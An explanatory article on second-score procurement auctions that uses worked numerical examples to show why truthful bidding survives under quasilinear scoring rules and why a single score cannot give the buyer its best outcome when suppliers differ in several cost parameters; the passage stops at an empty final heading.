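# Why second-score auctions are hard: several private attributes and the limits of a single score

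## Second-price auctions, scoring rules and private information

A second-score auction is a way to buy something when the buyer cares about quality as well as price. Each supplier offers a price and a level of quality, a formula published beforehand turns each offer into a single score, and the highest score wins. The winner may then deliver any mix of price and quality that scores as high as the runner-up's offer. The format comes from auction theory, the branch of economics that studies how people bid under different rules. It adapts the second-price auction, an older and very well-behaved format, to purchases such as roadworks or reserve electricity, where the cheapest offer may not be the best.

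If a contract can specify quality, suppliers in a second-score auction still have good reason to bid honestly in a wide range of settings. A single score can achieve the buyer's own best outcome when suppliers differ in one cost parameter, but generally not when they differ in several. If nobody can verify quality, the score has no reliable basis.

### Why honest bidding pays in a second-price auction

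In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), the economist William Vickrey worked out the argument mainly for sales, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. For purchases, the lowest bidder wins the contract and is paid the second-lowest bid.

Suppose three firms could do the same job, at costs of 70, 80 and 95, and each submits a sealed bid equal to its cost. The firm with a cost of 70 wins, is paid the second-lowest bid of 80 and makes a profit of 10. It could not have done better with a different bid. With a bid of 60 or 79 it would still have won and been paid 80, but with a bid of 85 it would have made no profit, because the firm that bid 80 would have won the job. The firm with a cost of 80 could not have done better either. To win, it would have had to bid below 70, and it would then have been paid 70 for a job that costs it 80.

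Bidding its own cost is a dominant strategy for the firm, meaning that it does at least as well as any other bid, whatever the rivals do. If the lowest rival bid is *r* and the firm's cost is *c*, the firm earns *r* − *c* by bidding below *r* and nothing by bidding above it. The firm's bid doesn't affect *r*, only whether the firm wins at that price. The firm wants to win when *r* is above *c* and lose when *r* is below *c*, and a bid of exactly *c* always produces that result.

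In an ordinary sealed tender, the winner receives its own price, so a firm that bids its cost earns nothing, and the right margin depends on what the others are likely to ask. In the simplest selling case, with *N* similar bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Vickrey found that each should bid (*N* − 1)/*N* of its value, which is half with two bidders and nine-tenths with ten. The average price is then the same as under the second-price rule. When the bidders are not alike, the ordinary tender can give the object to a bidder who doesn't value it most, and even when they are alike, every bidder has to study the others. Vickrey thought that avoiding this study was one of the main attractions of the second price, "a considerable saving in mental strain".

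He also saw that bidders might collude, and that the party running the auction might plant a false bid. In the example, an invented offer of 71 would cut the payment to the winner from 80 to 71. His remedy was to have a trustworthy outsider receive and certify all the bids before anyone opened them.

The argument rests on three conditions, and they matter for everything that follows.

Each firm has to know its own cost. The standard counterexample in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020) is an oil lease. Several companies bid for the right to drill in an unexplored area. Each has its own geological tests and would revise its estimate of the lease's value if it saw the others' results, so "bid what it is worth to you" is poor advice.

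The payment has to be based on the rival bid that the winner had to beat. If the buyer paid the third-lowest bid instead, the firm with a cost of 80 could bid 65, undercut the firm bidding 70, and collect 95.

Finally, the terms that the rivals' bids impose on the winner must reduce to one number, and the winner's profit must fall steadily as that number becomes less favorable. This assumption is easy to overlook when the job is fixed and only the price varies. A firm would rather be paid 80 than 79, and 79 than 78, until the price falls below its cost and it no longer wants the job. Once quality also varies, an offer has at least two parts, and it is unclear what "the second-best offer" means or what matching it would involve.

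### Scores in place of prices

Public buyers have long scored bids on more than price. In the "A+B bidding" that American highway authorities use, a contractor bids a price and a number of days, and the authority adds a charge to the price for each day the work will disrupt traffic. At $20,000 a day, for example, an offer of $10 million and 100 days counts as $12 million. *Properties of scoring auctions* (Asker and Cantillon, 2008) reports that by 2003, 38 states used the method for large projects in which time was critical. It also reports that European Union directives of 2004 required public buyers who judge offers on more than price to publish the weights in advance, and that public procurement was then worth about 16% of the EU's GDP. Other buyers divide the price by a quality score. According to *Beyond Quasilinearity* (Hanazono, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2024), most public contracts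 in Japan go to the bidder with the lowest price per point of quality, and transport departments in US states such as Alaska, Florida and Michigan use an equivalent formula.

All of these are scoring rules: published formulas that turn an offer of price and quality into one number. Most of the theory concerns a family called quasilinear rules, in which the score is points for quality minus price. In symbols, an offer with price *p* and quality *q* scores

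*S*(*p*, *q*) = *φ*(*q*) − *p*,

where *φ* is the points schedule. Quality may be a list of several attributes, and *φ* then gives points for the whole list. A+B bidding fits the form, since a day saved is worth a fixed sum whatever the price. A ratio of price to quality does not fit it, because there the value of an extra point of quality depends on the price that goes with it.

*Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions* (Che, 1993) set up this theory by studying government purchases in which firms bid on both price and quality. A small example from Che shows how the formats differ. Two suppliers offer (7, 5) and (5, 3), and the offers score 10 and 8. If the first number in each pair is the price and the second is the quality, one rule that produces these scores gives every valid offer 7 points, adds 2 for each unit of quality and subtracts the price. The first supplier then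 scores 7 + 10 − 7 = 10, and the second scores 7 + 6 − 5 = 8.

The first supplier wins either way. In a first-score auction it delivers what it offered, quality 5 at a price of 7. In a second-score auction it needs to reach only 8, and it may do so however it likes. It could supply quality 5 and charge 9, or quality 4 and charge 7, or quality 3 and charge 5. (Che also considered a "second preferred offer" format, in which the winner must match the runner-up's actual price and quality, here 5 and 3, and has no freedom to choose another mix.)

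Which mix will the winner pick? That depends on its costs. Say that quality 3 costs it 4.5, quality 4 costs 5.5, quality 5 costs 7 and quality 6 costs 9.5. At a required score of 8 it can charge 5, 7, 9 or 11 for these levels, and its profits are 0.5, 1.5, 2 and 1.5. It chooses quality 5. Had the runner-up scored 9 instead of 8, every one of the four prices would have been lower by 1, every profit too, and quality 5 would still have been the best choice. This is the special convenience of quasilinear rules. The winner's profit is

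*φ*(*q*) − *c*(*q*) − *s*,

where *c*(*q*) is its cost and *s* the score it must reach, and since *s* is simply subtracted at the end, a tougher rival takes money from the winner without changing the quality it wants to supply.

The highest score this supplier can reach without a loss is 10, from quality 5 sold at its cost of 7. This is its break-even score, also called its pseudotype when the scoring rule is quasilinear. Vickrey's argument applies to this score, because an offer that scores 10 wins when the best rival score is below 10 and loses when it is above 10, which is what the supplier wants in each case. Here the supplier wins against an 8 and keeps the difference of 2, just as the firm with a cost of 70 kept the difference between 70 and 80.

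### What suppliers know and what it costs the buyer

A supplier's type is everything it knows privately that matters to the deal. In the auction with costs of 70, 80 and 95, each supplier's type is one number, its cost. When quality can vary, a type will often consist of more than one number. A builder with a depot next to the site may have a low fixed cost but old machinery that makes every improvement expensive, while a distant rival has the opposite profile. One reason Asker and Cantillon give for allowing several private attributes in their model is that the supplier that is cheapest for a basic version need not be the cheapest once the buyer asks for something better.

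An auction is a type of mechanism. The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), following the economist Leonid Hurwicz, describes a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a fixed rule converts the messages into an outcome. The designer has to accept that suppliers will send whatever message suits them. The resulting loss is easiest to see with only one supplier.

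Suppose each unit of quality costs the supplier either 1 or 2, with equal chances, and only the supplier knows which. The buyer wants three units even from the expensive type and offers 6 for them, which just covers that type's cost. But the cheap type can accept the same offer, spend 3 and keep 3. Any separate contract for the cheap type, perhaps for more quality, must therefore leave it a profit of at least 3, or it will pose as the expensive type. The requirement that no type gains by posing as another is called an incentive constraint. The profit of 3, which the supplier keeps only because the buyer doesn't know its type, is called an information rent. The winner's profit of 10 in the three-firm auction is also an information rent, because a buyer who knew that the job cost 70 would have offered little more than 70.

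Because of these rents, an efficient mechanism, which maximizes the total gain of buyer and suppliers however they divide it, can differ from a buyer-optimal one, which maximizes the buyer's own expected gain given what the buyer does not know. Suppose the third unit of quality is worth 2.5 to the buyer. Buying it from the expensive type is efficient, since it costs only 2. But if the buyer asks the expensive type for two units instead of three, the cheap type's rent drops from 3 to 2. The buyer gives up a gain of 0.5 in half of the cases and saves 1 in the other half, so a buyer maximizing its own gain will ask for less quality than efficiency requires. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014) describes the same tension in the regulation of monopolies, where a regulator has to weigh the firm's efficiency against the value of extracting its rents.

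### Three senses of "hard"

People who call second-score auctions hard may mean any of three things. Truthful bidding may no longer be best for each supplier. The winner may not be the efficient supplier, or may not deliver the efficient quality. Or the buyer may get a worse deal than some other mechanism would have given it.

An auction can encourage honest bids and benefit the buyer without being efficient, even when quality plays no role. Suppose the job is worth 100 to the buyer, who announces that it will pay no more than 75. The firm with a cost of 70 still does best to bid 70, and it now receives 75 instead of 80, so the buyer is better off. But if the lowest cost is 78, there is no deal and a possible gain of 22 is lost, so the limit is not efficient. Whether it benefits the buyer overall depends on how likely such cases are.

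When suppliers also compete on quality, the gap between what is efficient and what is best for the buyer appears in the scoring rule. If the points for quality match its value to the buyer, the winner chooses the efficient quality. Che showed that this is more than a self-interested buyer wants, so the buyer's best rule gives quality fewer points than it is worth. In Che's model, suppliers differ in one cost parameter. Asker and Cantillon report that when suppliers differ in several, the buyer still wants to distort quality, but a quasilinear score can no longer produce the best distortion, even though bidding under it remains orderly. For contractible quality, then, the difficulty lies mostly in the buyer's problem of designing the auction rather than in the supplier's problem of deciding what to bid.

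### Three kinds of quality

The results also depend on what sort of thing quality is, and the literature uses the one word for at least three.

In the models of Che and of Asker and Cantillon, a supplier chooses its quality, and the contract can bind it to that choice. For example, a road contractor can spend more to reopen the road sooner, and anybody can count the days until it reopens. When quality is fully contractible in this way, a points schedule helps select the winner and also influences what the winner supplies.

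Sometimes quality can be checked but is already fixed, like the location of a warehouse or the capacity of a machine that a firm has already built. *Implementing optimal procurement auctions with exogenous quality* (Naegelen, 2002) studies purchases in which the firms' qualities are given in advance and known to all of them. Points for quality cannot lead these firms to offer anything better, so they only affect who wins and at what price. The buyer may still want to adjust the points, because giving the better firm a smaller advantage forces it to compete harder on price.

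Quality that nobody can verify causes trouble because no contract can enforce it. A supplier that promises quality 5 can deliver 3 and face no penalty. Every bidder therefore promises whatever earns the most points, and price alone decides the winner. That would be tolerable if price and quality were unrelated. But Lopomo, Persico and Villa (2022) point out that a supplier may well be cheap because it uses shoddy materials and less-qualified workers, while a good contractor has high costs and cannot afford to bid low. Suppose that, of the three firms in the earlier example, the one with a cost of 70 does work worth 75 to the buyer and the one with a cost of 80 does work worth 120. Both bid their true costs, as they should by Vickrey's argument. The firm with a cost of 70 wins, and the buyer pays it 80 for work worth 75. The firm with a cost of 80 loses, although its work would have created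 a gain of 40.

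## Second-score auctions when suppliers differ in one cost parameter

In Che's model of contractible quality, suppliers have the same cost function, *c*(*q*, *θ*), and differ only in the value of *θ*, which each supplier knows only for itself. A higher *θ* raises both the cost of the job and the cost of each further unit of quality, so the supplier that is cheapest for a modest job is also cheapest for an excellent one. The values of *θ* are independent draws from a distribution that everyone knows, and only the winner spends anything on quality.

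In this example, a buyer values quality *q* at *v*(*q*) = 3√*q* and faces two suppliers, whose cost of providing it is *θq*. The strong supplier has *θ* = 1 and the weak one has *θ* = 2. To begin with, the buyer gives quality as many points as it is worth, so an offer of quality *q* at price *p* scores 3√*q* − *p*.

### Quality first, then the score

Suppose a supplier has decided, for whatever reason, to make an offer that scores *t*. It can do so with any quality, as long as it charges 3√*q* − *t*. Its profit if it has to deliver that offer is then

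3√*q* − *θq* − *t*.

Since *t* is a fixed amount here, the best quality is the one that maximizes 3√*q* − *θq*. A little more quality adds 1.5/√*q* points per unit and costs *θ* per unit, and the two are equal at *q* = 2.25 for the strong supplier and at *q* = 0.5625 for the weak one. Neither supplier needs to know how many rivals it has or how likely it is to win. A supplier planning to offer any other quality could switch to this one and adjust its price to keep the score the same, which would raise its profit without changing its chance of winning. Nishimura (2012), in *Optimal Design of Scoring Auction with Multidimensional Quality*, proves the same for any quasilinear rule and any number of quality attributes.

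The next step is a change of variables. Write *k*(*θ*) for a supplier's break-even score, the largest value of points minus cost that it can reach. It equals 2.25 for the strong supplier and 1.125 for the weak one. A winner that has to reach a score of *s* earns

*k*(*θ*) − *s*.

A bidder in Vickrey's auction who values the object at *k*(*θ*) and pays *s* earns the same profit, so offering the break-even score is a dominant strategy.

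In the example, the strong supplier offers quality 2.25 at its cost of 2.25, and the weak one offers quality 0.5625 at its cost of 1.125. The strong supplier wins and has to match the weak supplier's score of 1.125. It keeps its quality at 2.25, which is worth 4.5 points, and raises its price to 3.375. Its profit is 1.125, the difference between the two scores, and the buyer's gain is 4.5 − 3.375, also 1.125.

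In a first-score auction the strong supplier would choose the same quality, but it would have to decide how far above its cost to bid. To do that, it would need to know how its rivals' costs are distributed and trust them to make similar calculations. With one rival, whose *θ* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 2, the equilibrium price is about 2.94, for a profit of 0.69, the same as its average profit in the second-score auction. Che showed that the two formats give the buyer the same expected result when points equal value. *Bidding in sealed-bid and English multi-attribute auctions* (David, Azoulay-Schwartz and Kraus, 2005) proves this for any announced scoring rule in its model. It also covers an open auction in which suppliers keep improving their offers. There the buyer's result differs only by a constant that depends on the smallest improvement the buyer allows.

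### Why the winner must be free to choose its mix

Che's "second preferred offer" format, in which the winner has to copy the runner-up's exact price and quality, has no dominant strategy. Suppose the rival's offer scores 1.5. If that offer is quality 1 at a price of 1.5, the strong supplier earns 0.5 by beating and copying it. If it is quality 6.25 at a price of 6, it also scores 7.5 − 6 = 1.5, but copying it costs 6.25, so the strong supplier would lose 0.25.

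The strong supplier wants to win against one of these offers and lose to the other. But both offers score 1.5, so any bid that beats one also beats the other. The best bid therefore depends on a guess about the rival's mix. In the ordinary second-score auction, the supplier is indifferent between the two cases, since it would have to provide a score of 1.5 in both and could do so with quality 2.25.

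Che found that if the scoring rule matches the buyer's true value, the copying format gives the buyer the same expected gain as the other formats. *Levelling the Field through Scoring Auctions* (Christensen, 2008) reports another finding by Che, that no scoring rule lets the copying format reach the buyer's best outcome. David and colleagues left the format out of their analysis because they thought it neither fair nor realistic to make a firm match another firm's exact terms.

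### Why the buyer gives quality too few points

The buyer wants less than the efficient quality because asking a weak type for less lowers the rent of a stronger one, just as it does when the buyer faces a single supplier. Rewriting the winner's profit shows how this works in an auction.

Lower a supplier's *θ* by 0.01 and leave its quality alone. Its cost falls by 0.01 times *q*, so its break-even score rises by about the same amount. Adding up such small steps from the runner-up's *θ* to the winner's gives the winner's whole profit:

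*k*(*θ*₁) − *k*(*θ*₂) = ∫ *q*(*z*) d*z*, with *z* running from *θ*₁ to *θ*₂.

Here *q*(*z*) is the quality that a supplier with *θ* = *z* would choose. The integral from 1 to 2 is 1.125, as it should be. So the strong supplier's profit depends on how much quality weaker types would supply, including types that are not in the auction, and it falls if the scoring rule leads those types to supply less.

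To see how much less the buyer should want, suppose *θ* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 2, and consider the types between 1.50 and 1.51, who make up 1% of all suppliers. If the buyer has them supply one small unit less, it loses that unit's value minus its cost of about 1.5, but only when one of them wins. In return, half of all suppliers have *θ* below 1.5, and the rent of each falls by 0.01 per unit removed. Saving 0.01 on half of all suppliers is equivalent to saving 0.5 on 1% of them, so the buyer gains by reducing what these types supply until the last unit is worth 0.5 more than it costs.

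For a general distribution, the figure of 0.5 becomes *F*(*θ*)/*f*(*θ*), the share of suppliers who are better than *θ* divided by the density of suppliers at *θ*. The buyer should act as if a supplier's cost were its virtual cost,

*c*(*q*, *θ*) + *c*<sub>θ</sub>(*q*, *θ*) · *F*(*θ*)/*f*(*θ*),

where *c*<sub>θ</sub> is the rate at which cost rises with *θ*. The chance that a type wins multiplies both the loss and the saving, so it cancels. That is why the number of bidders does not appear in the formula, and why Che's optimal rule is the same for two suppliers as for twenty.

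In the example, *F*/*f* is *θ* − 1, so the virtual cost is *θq* + (*θ* − 1)*q* = (2*θ* − 1)*q*. For the strong supplier this equals the true cost, because there is no better type whose rent could rise. For the weak supplier it is 3 per unit instead of 2. Maximizing 3√*q* − (2*θ* − 1)*q* gives a quality of 2.25/(2*θ* − 1)². The strong supplier should still deliver the efficient quality of 2.25, but the weak one should deliver only 0.25 instead of the efficient 0.5625.

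The buyer cannot order these amounts directly, since it doesn't know anyone's *θ*. It needs a points schedule that makes each supplier choose the right amount. A supplier stops adding quality when the next unit brings exactly *θ* points. The type that should stop at *q* is *θ* = 0.75/√*q* + 0.5, so this must also be the number of points per unit at *q*. Summing over units gives

*φ*(*q*) = 1.5√*q* + 0.5*q*

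in place of 3√*q*. At a quality of 0.25 the next unit now brings 2 points, although it is worth 3 to the buyer. The gap shrinks as quality rises and disappears at 2.25.

Bidding is as simple as before. The break-even scores are now 1.125 and 0.375. The strong supplier delivers quality 2.25 for a price of 3 and earns 0.75 instead of 1.125, while the buyer's gain rises from 1.125 to 1.5. The buyer does worse when both suppliers are weak, getting 1 instead of 1.125, but it gains from the change on average. The following figures show the expected results for two suppliers with *θ* spread evenly between 1 and 2.

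| Points for quality | Buyer's gain | Suppliers' profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3√*q* (true value) | 1.381 | 0.357 | 1.738 |
| 2.49√*q* (best single weight) | 1.442 | 0.246 | 1.688 |
| 1.5√*q* + 0.5*q* (optimal) | 1.458 | 0.222 | 1.680 |

The middle row shows a simpler remedy, which keeps the shape of the buyer's value but gives it less weight. Christensen derives a formula for the best weight with two suppliers and a square-root value, which is 0.83 of the true weight for these numbers. Using this weight achieves about four-fifths of the increase in the buyer's gain that the optimal rule would. David and colleagues also prefer to change only the weights, because bidders find that kind of rule easier to follow.

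Christensen mainly studies suppliers with different strengths. The cost of supplying quality *q* is *A*/*θ* + *θq*, so a firm that produces quality cheaply has a high fixed cost, and the buyer values quality at √*q* plus a constant. If the buyer awards *α*√*q* points for quality, a supplier's break-even score is (*α*² − 4*A*)/(4*θ*). Setting *α* to 2√*A* makes this score zero for every supplier, whatever its *θ*, and the winner earns no profit. For *θ* between 1 and 2, the buyer prefers this weight to any other once *A* exceeds about 0.17 (Christensen treats values of *A* up to 0.25). Break-even scores can be equalized this way only because *θ* determines both the fixed cost and the cost of producing quality. If a firm could have a low fixed cost and also produce quality cheaply, no single weight would give all suppliers the same break-even score.

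Che's construction also needs virtual cost to rise with *θ*, as 2*θ* − 1 does. If virtual cost falls over some range, the buyer has to treat a group of types alike, which is called ironing. *Procurement when price and quality matter* (Asker and Cantillon, 2010) finds that when suppliers have both a private fixed cost and a private marginal cost, scoring auctions capture a large part of the possible improvement but not all of it.

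### What the buyer has to know and to promise

The optimal rule depends on the buyer's beliefs about costs. If the lowest possible *θ* were 0.5 instead of 1, with all values up to 2 still equally likely, the schedule would be 1.5√*q* + 0.25*q*. If the lowest possible *θ* were zero, it would be 1.5√*q*, half the true value.

*Scoring and Favoritism in Optimal Procurement Design* (Andreyanov, Krasikov and Suzdaltsev, 2024) gives a closed formula for a family of cases that includes this last one. The best score is *v*(*q*)/(1 + *δE*) − *p*, where *E* is the percentage by which cost rises when *θ* rises by 1%, and *δ* describes how *θ* is distributed between 0 and 1. When *δ* = *E* = 1, the buyer halves the points for quality. The buyer should reward quality less when the firms' costs differ more.

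*Design of Multidimensional Franchise Auctions by an Ignorant Principal* proves that, in settings like Che's, a buyer who knows nothing about costs can find an optimal rule only if all bidders have the same variable costs. If firms differ only in a fixed cost, a better firm gains nothing extra when a weaker one supplies more quality, so the buyer has no reason to award points that differ from its true value. When variable costs differ, an uninformed buyer can still run an honest auction and obtain efficient quality by awarding points equal to value, but it cannot be sure of obtaining its own best outcome.

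The optimal rule also requires the buyer to stick to terms it will sometimes regret. Suppose both suppliers turn out to be weak. The winner delivers quality 0.25 for a price of 0.5. Raising quality to the efficient level of 0.5625 would cost another 0.625 and be worth another 0.75 to the buyer, so both sides would like to rewrite the contract. But the low quality is there to make it unattractive for a strong supplier to pose as a weak one, and the rule loses this effect if suppliers expect a revision. A strong supplier's cost per unit of quality is 1 lower than a weak supplier's, so posing as weak gains it 0.25 if the contract stays at quality 0.25, but 0.5625 if the buyer later pays for the efficient level.

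Che concluded that a buyer who can't commit to a scoring rule can feasibly use only one, its own true valuation of the offers. Publishing the weights in advance, as European law requires of public buyers, can commit the buyer to a way of ranking offers, but it doesn't by itself prevent the buyer and the winner from changing the contract afterwards.

### Many qualities, one private parameter

Actual tenders often score several attributes together, such as delivery date, safety and durability. The number of attributes does not affect bidding, because each supplier still looks for the combination that maximizes points minus cost, and that maximum is a single number. The buyer's task does get harder, because the buyer needs a points schedule that gives suppliers the right incentives on several attributes at once.

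Nishimura has an example in which Che's formula, applied to each attribute separately, goes wrong. There are two attributes, each between 0 and 1. The buyer values them at *q*₁ + *q*₂ + 100, and they cost *θ*(*q*₁² + *q*₂²) + *q*₁*q*₂, with *θ* again spread evenly between 1 and 2. The buyer wants the best supplier to deliver one-third of each. The attribute-by-attribute formula awards

100 + ½(*q*₁ + *q*₂) + ¾(*q*₁² + *q*₂²)

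points. The squared terms reward specialization, and the best supplier does better with all of one attribute and none of the other. Its margin of points over cost is then 100.25, against 100.17 for the offer the buyer wants.

Awarding 100 + *m* + 1.5*m*² points, where *m* is the lower of the two levels, solves the problem. A balanced offer gets as many points as before, but a supplier that raises only one attribute gets no extra points, so the best supplier again offers one-third of each.

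Nishimura's general construction has this shape, with extra points only when all attributes rise together. It is sure to work if the attributes are complements in the virtual surplus, which is the buyer's value minus the virtual cost. Roughly, if raising one attribute is worthwhile when the others are low, it must also be worthwhile when they are high. The buyer then wants more of everything from a better supplier. (The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the example above does not meet it.)

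Without complementarity, the buyer may want different types of supplier to be strong in different attributes. In another of Nishimura's examples, each attribute has only the levels 1 and 2, and the buyer wants the better half of the suppliers to deliver (2, 1) and the worse half (1, 2). A single score still leads every type to the right choice if it awards 49 points for (2, 1), 52 for (1, 2) and none for any other combination. No schedule that gives extra points when the attributes rise together can do this.

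Many agencies score each attribute separately and add up the results. Nishimura shows that this can fail when more of one attribute makes another more expensive. If finishing a highway early makes durability more expensive, the agency should score the date and durability jointly. If a durable road is cheaper to maintain, the agency can score maintenance separately. The journal version, *Optimal design of scoring auctions with multidimensional quality* (Nishimura, 2015), concludes that adding up separate scores can be optimal if the attributes do not raise each other's costs, but cannot be if they do so strongly enough.

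All of this assumes that a supplier with a lower *θ* is better at every attribute. Nishimura points out that the model cannot describe two firms when one is better at speed and the other at durability. Describing them takes at least two private numbers, and Nishimura left that case open.

### Costs that losers bear and costs that rivals share

Even with only one private parameter, Che's results depend on other assumptions. Andreyanov and colleagues drop one of these, that only the winner pays for quality. A firm's experience and past performance may count toward its score, but the firm has to build them up before the auction and gets nothing back if it loses. A firm that expects to win less often will therefore want to invest less, so it no longer chooses quality separately from its score.

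The optimal quality now falls as the number of bidders rises, and the best scoring rule also changes. Stronger competition calls for steeper rewards for quality if firms differ more in production costs than in investment costs, and for flatter rewards if they differ more in investment costs. Even when firms are identical, the buyer may do better by favoring one, because it indirectly pays for the investments that losers waste. When there is very little private information, the buyer does best to pick one supplier in advance. In one example with two identical firms, a partly biased auction gives the buyer about 3% more than either the best even-handed auction or a single chosen supplier.

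Branco (1997), in *The Design of Multidimensional Auctions*, instead assumes that firms' costs are correlated because part of the cost is common to all of them. For instance, two road builders may each have some information about how difficult the ground is. The buyer can then learn something about the winner's cost from the rival's offer, so the best quality to order depends on both offers. A quasilinear score cannot adjust quality in this way, because the runner-up's score changes what the winner earns but not the quality it chooses. That property is convenient only when costs are independent.

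Branco found that the buyer needs two stages to reach the optimal outcome. The buyer first selects a firm, then bargains with it to readjust the quality. The buyer plans this change from the start, and firms take it into account when they make their offers. In Che's model, by contrast, a later change to the contract would undo the optimal rule.

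## Second-score auctions when suppliers differ in several cost parameters

Suppose a factory and a workshop compete for a contract, and quality *q* is again worth 3√*q* to the buyer. The factory pays 1.125 to set up the job and 1 per unit of quality. The workshop has no set-up cost but pays 2 per unit. The workshop is cheaper for any quality below 1.125 and the factory for any quality above it, so neither is the better supplier at every quality, and Che's single parameter *θ* cannot describe this pair.

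Asker and Cantillon extended the theory to such cases, partly to fit actual bids. In their model, a supplier's type *θ* is a list of any number of cost parameters, and quality *Q* is a list of attributes. When one parameter determines all of a supplier's costs, each value of *θ* leads to one price and one quality, so the equilibrium offers must lie on a single curve in a chart of price against quality. With two or more parameters, offers can scatter across the chart.

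### From several parameters to one number

Under a quasilinear rule, the score *s* that a winner has to reach still comes off its profit as a fixed sum, so the winner still picks the quality at which points exceed cost by the most. That largest margin is its pseudotype,

*k*(*θ*) = max<sub>*Q*</sub> [*φ*(*Q*) − *c*(*Q*, *θ*)],

and its profit is *k*(*θ*) − *s*. It makes no difference to this calculation whether *θ* is one number or ten.

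If the buyer awards 3√*q* points for quality *q*, a supplier with fixed cost *f* and marginal cost *m* chooses a quality of 2.25/*m*² and has a pseudotype of 2.25/*m* − *f*. The factory chooses quality 2.25 and the workshop 0.5625, yet both have a pseudotype of 1.125. If either wins against a third firm whose offer scores 0.5, it earns 0.625. The factory would charge 4 and spend 3.375, while the workshop would charge 1.75 and spend 1.125.

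Vickrey's argument depends only on the pseudotype, so both firms have the same dominant strategy of making an offer that scores 1.125. Truthful bidding therefore remains a dominant strategy with any number of private cost parameters. Feffer (2024), in *Scoring Auctions with Coarse Beliefs*, attributes this to the winner's freedom to choose its mix, which lets a factory match a workshop's score without any penalty for having a very different cost structure.

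The auction is also efficient if the points awarded for quality equal the buyer's value for it. A supplier's pseudotype is then the largest total gain that the supplier and the buyer can create together. The supplier with the highest pseudotype wins and delivers the quality that produces this gain.

### What the pseudotype leaves out

A pseudotype of 1.125 could belong to the factory, the workshop or any firm in between, such as one with a marginal cost of 1.5 and a fixed cost of 0.375. Nobody can tell from this number alone how much quality the supplier would deliver or what it would charge.

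When the points for quality equal its value to the buyer, the score equals the buyer's gain, which is the value of the quality minus the price. The buyer is therefore indifferent between offers with the same score. For example, a high-quality job for 4 and a modest one for 1.75 are equally good purchases if both score 0.5.

The buyer does have a reason to care once it awards points that differ from value, as a self-interested buyer usually wants to. Suppose it awards only 2√*q* points. Suppliers now choose quality 1/*m*², and pseudotypes become 1/*m* − *f*. The workshop's pseudotype falls to 0.5 and the factory's to −0.125, so the factory can no longer make an offer with a positive score without a loss. The tie between the two firms therefore depended on both the scoring rule and their costs.

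Under the new rule, a factory with a fixed cost of 0.5 would have the same pseudotype as the workshop, so the two would tie. If the required score were 0.2, the factory would deliver quality 1 for a price of 1.8, and the workshop would deliver quality 0.25 for 0.8. The buyer values these qualities at 3 and 1.5, so it would gain 1.2 from the factory but only 0.7 from the workshop, even though both would deliver the same score.

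If factories and workshops with equal pseudotypes could bid differently, predicting the buyer's gain would require knowing which kind of firm tends to win as well as the distribution of winning scores.

### When one number is enough

In a second-score auction, suppliers with equal pseudotypes bid equal scores because their dominant strategy depends only on the pseudotype. In other formats, the assumption that bids depend only on pseudotypes needs a proof. Asker and Cantillon show that for every equilibrium of a scoring auction with a quasilinear rule, there is an equilibrium in which bids depend only on pseudotypes and each type has the same chance of winning and the same score to deliver.

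The difficult step is to rule out different treatment of suppliers with the same pseudotype. Such suppliers might be indifferent between an ambitious bid that wins often and a cautious bid that wins rarely but at a lower required score. Factories might then bid ambitiously and workshops cautiously. But a supplier with a slightly higher pseudotype values winning more, so it would strictly prefer the ambitious bid, while one with a slightly lower pseudotype would strictly prefer the cautious bid. The chance of winning would therefore have to jump at exactly that pseudotype. This chance never falls as the pseudotype rises and can't exceed 1, so it can jump only at isolated values, which a supplier has zero probability of drawing.

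Müller, Perea and Wolf (2007) noticed in *Combinatorial scoring auctions* that the argument also relies on an unstated assumption. The argument excludes bids with different chances of winning, but suppliers with the same pseudotype might still use different bids that produce the same expected result. Müller and colleagues couldn't prove that this doesn't happen either, so they explicitly assumed it doesn't in their own model.

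With the theorem, an analyst can solve the bidding problem without tracking each cost parameter separately. The analyst can work out how pseudotypes are distributed under the published rule, look up the equilibrium bids for an ordinary auction in which bidders' values equal their pseudotypes, and treat those bids as scores. Three conditions make this possible.

The scoring rule has to be quasilinear, so that raising the required score lowers any winner's profit by the same amount. Under other rules, a factory and a workshop that earn the same profit at one required score could earn different profits at another.

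Suppliers' types must be independent. Suppose a regional shortage of skilled labor raises everyone's marginal cost. The workshop, with its high marginal cost, will then suspect that its rivals' costs are high too, while the factory will expect stronger competition. Suppose also that each faces one rival. The workshop thinks the rival's offer is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 1, while the factory thinks it is equally likely to score anything from 0.5 to 1. In a first-score auction, where a higher-scoring offer is more likely to win but earns less profit, the workshop's best offer scores 0.5625 and the factory's 0.8125. They bid differently despite having equal pseudotypes, because each infers something different about the competition from its own costs. A factory could therefore beat a workshop with a somewhat higher pseudotype.

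Truthful bidding in a second-score auction does not require independence. Each of the two firms should offer a score of 1.125 whatever it believes about the rival, so their differing beliefs don't matter. Each firm must still know its own costs, unlike Branco's road builders. Asker and Cantillon therefore exempt formats with a dominant strategy from the independence condition.

Even when types are independent, a bidder needs more information in a first-score auction than in a second-score auction. Feffer analyzes two suppliers with private fixed and marginal costs and finds that each should offer what a firm with the same marginal cost but a higher fixed cost would offer to break even. If the rival's pseudotype is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.5, the factory should offer a score of 0.5625, the average pseudotype of the rivals it would beat. It does this by offering quality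 2.25 at a price of 3.9375, the break-even price for a firm with a marginal cost of 1 and a fixed cost of 1.6875. Under a quasilinear rule, the factory needs only two averages from the population of possible rivals to find this bid, and it might get them from market research. It needs neither average in the second-score auction, where the ranking of suppliers does not depend on how types are distributed.

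The last condition is that the buyer awards a single contract. With several contracts, a supplier needs a pseudotype for each set of contracts it might win, because winning one may make another cheaper or harder to fulfill. Each supplier therefore needs three pseudotypes for two contracts and 1,023 for ten. Müller and colleagues extend the theorem to this case.

Truthful bidding can still be optimal here if each winner's terms depend on how much its presence reduces the score the others contribute. Suppose one builder has break-even scores of 5 for a road, 2 for a bridge and 7 for both, and a second builder has 4, 4 and 7. The best division gives the road to the first builder and the bridge to the second, for a total of 9. Without the first builder, the second could reach 7 by doing both jobs, but with the first present it contributes only 4. The first therefore has to deliver the difference,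 a score of 3, and keeps a profit of 2. By the same reasoning, the second delivers a score of 2 and also keeps 2. Each builder then chooses the quality of its own job, and the outcome is efficient if points equal value.

### Why scores do not reveal costs

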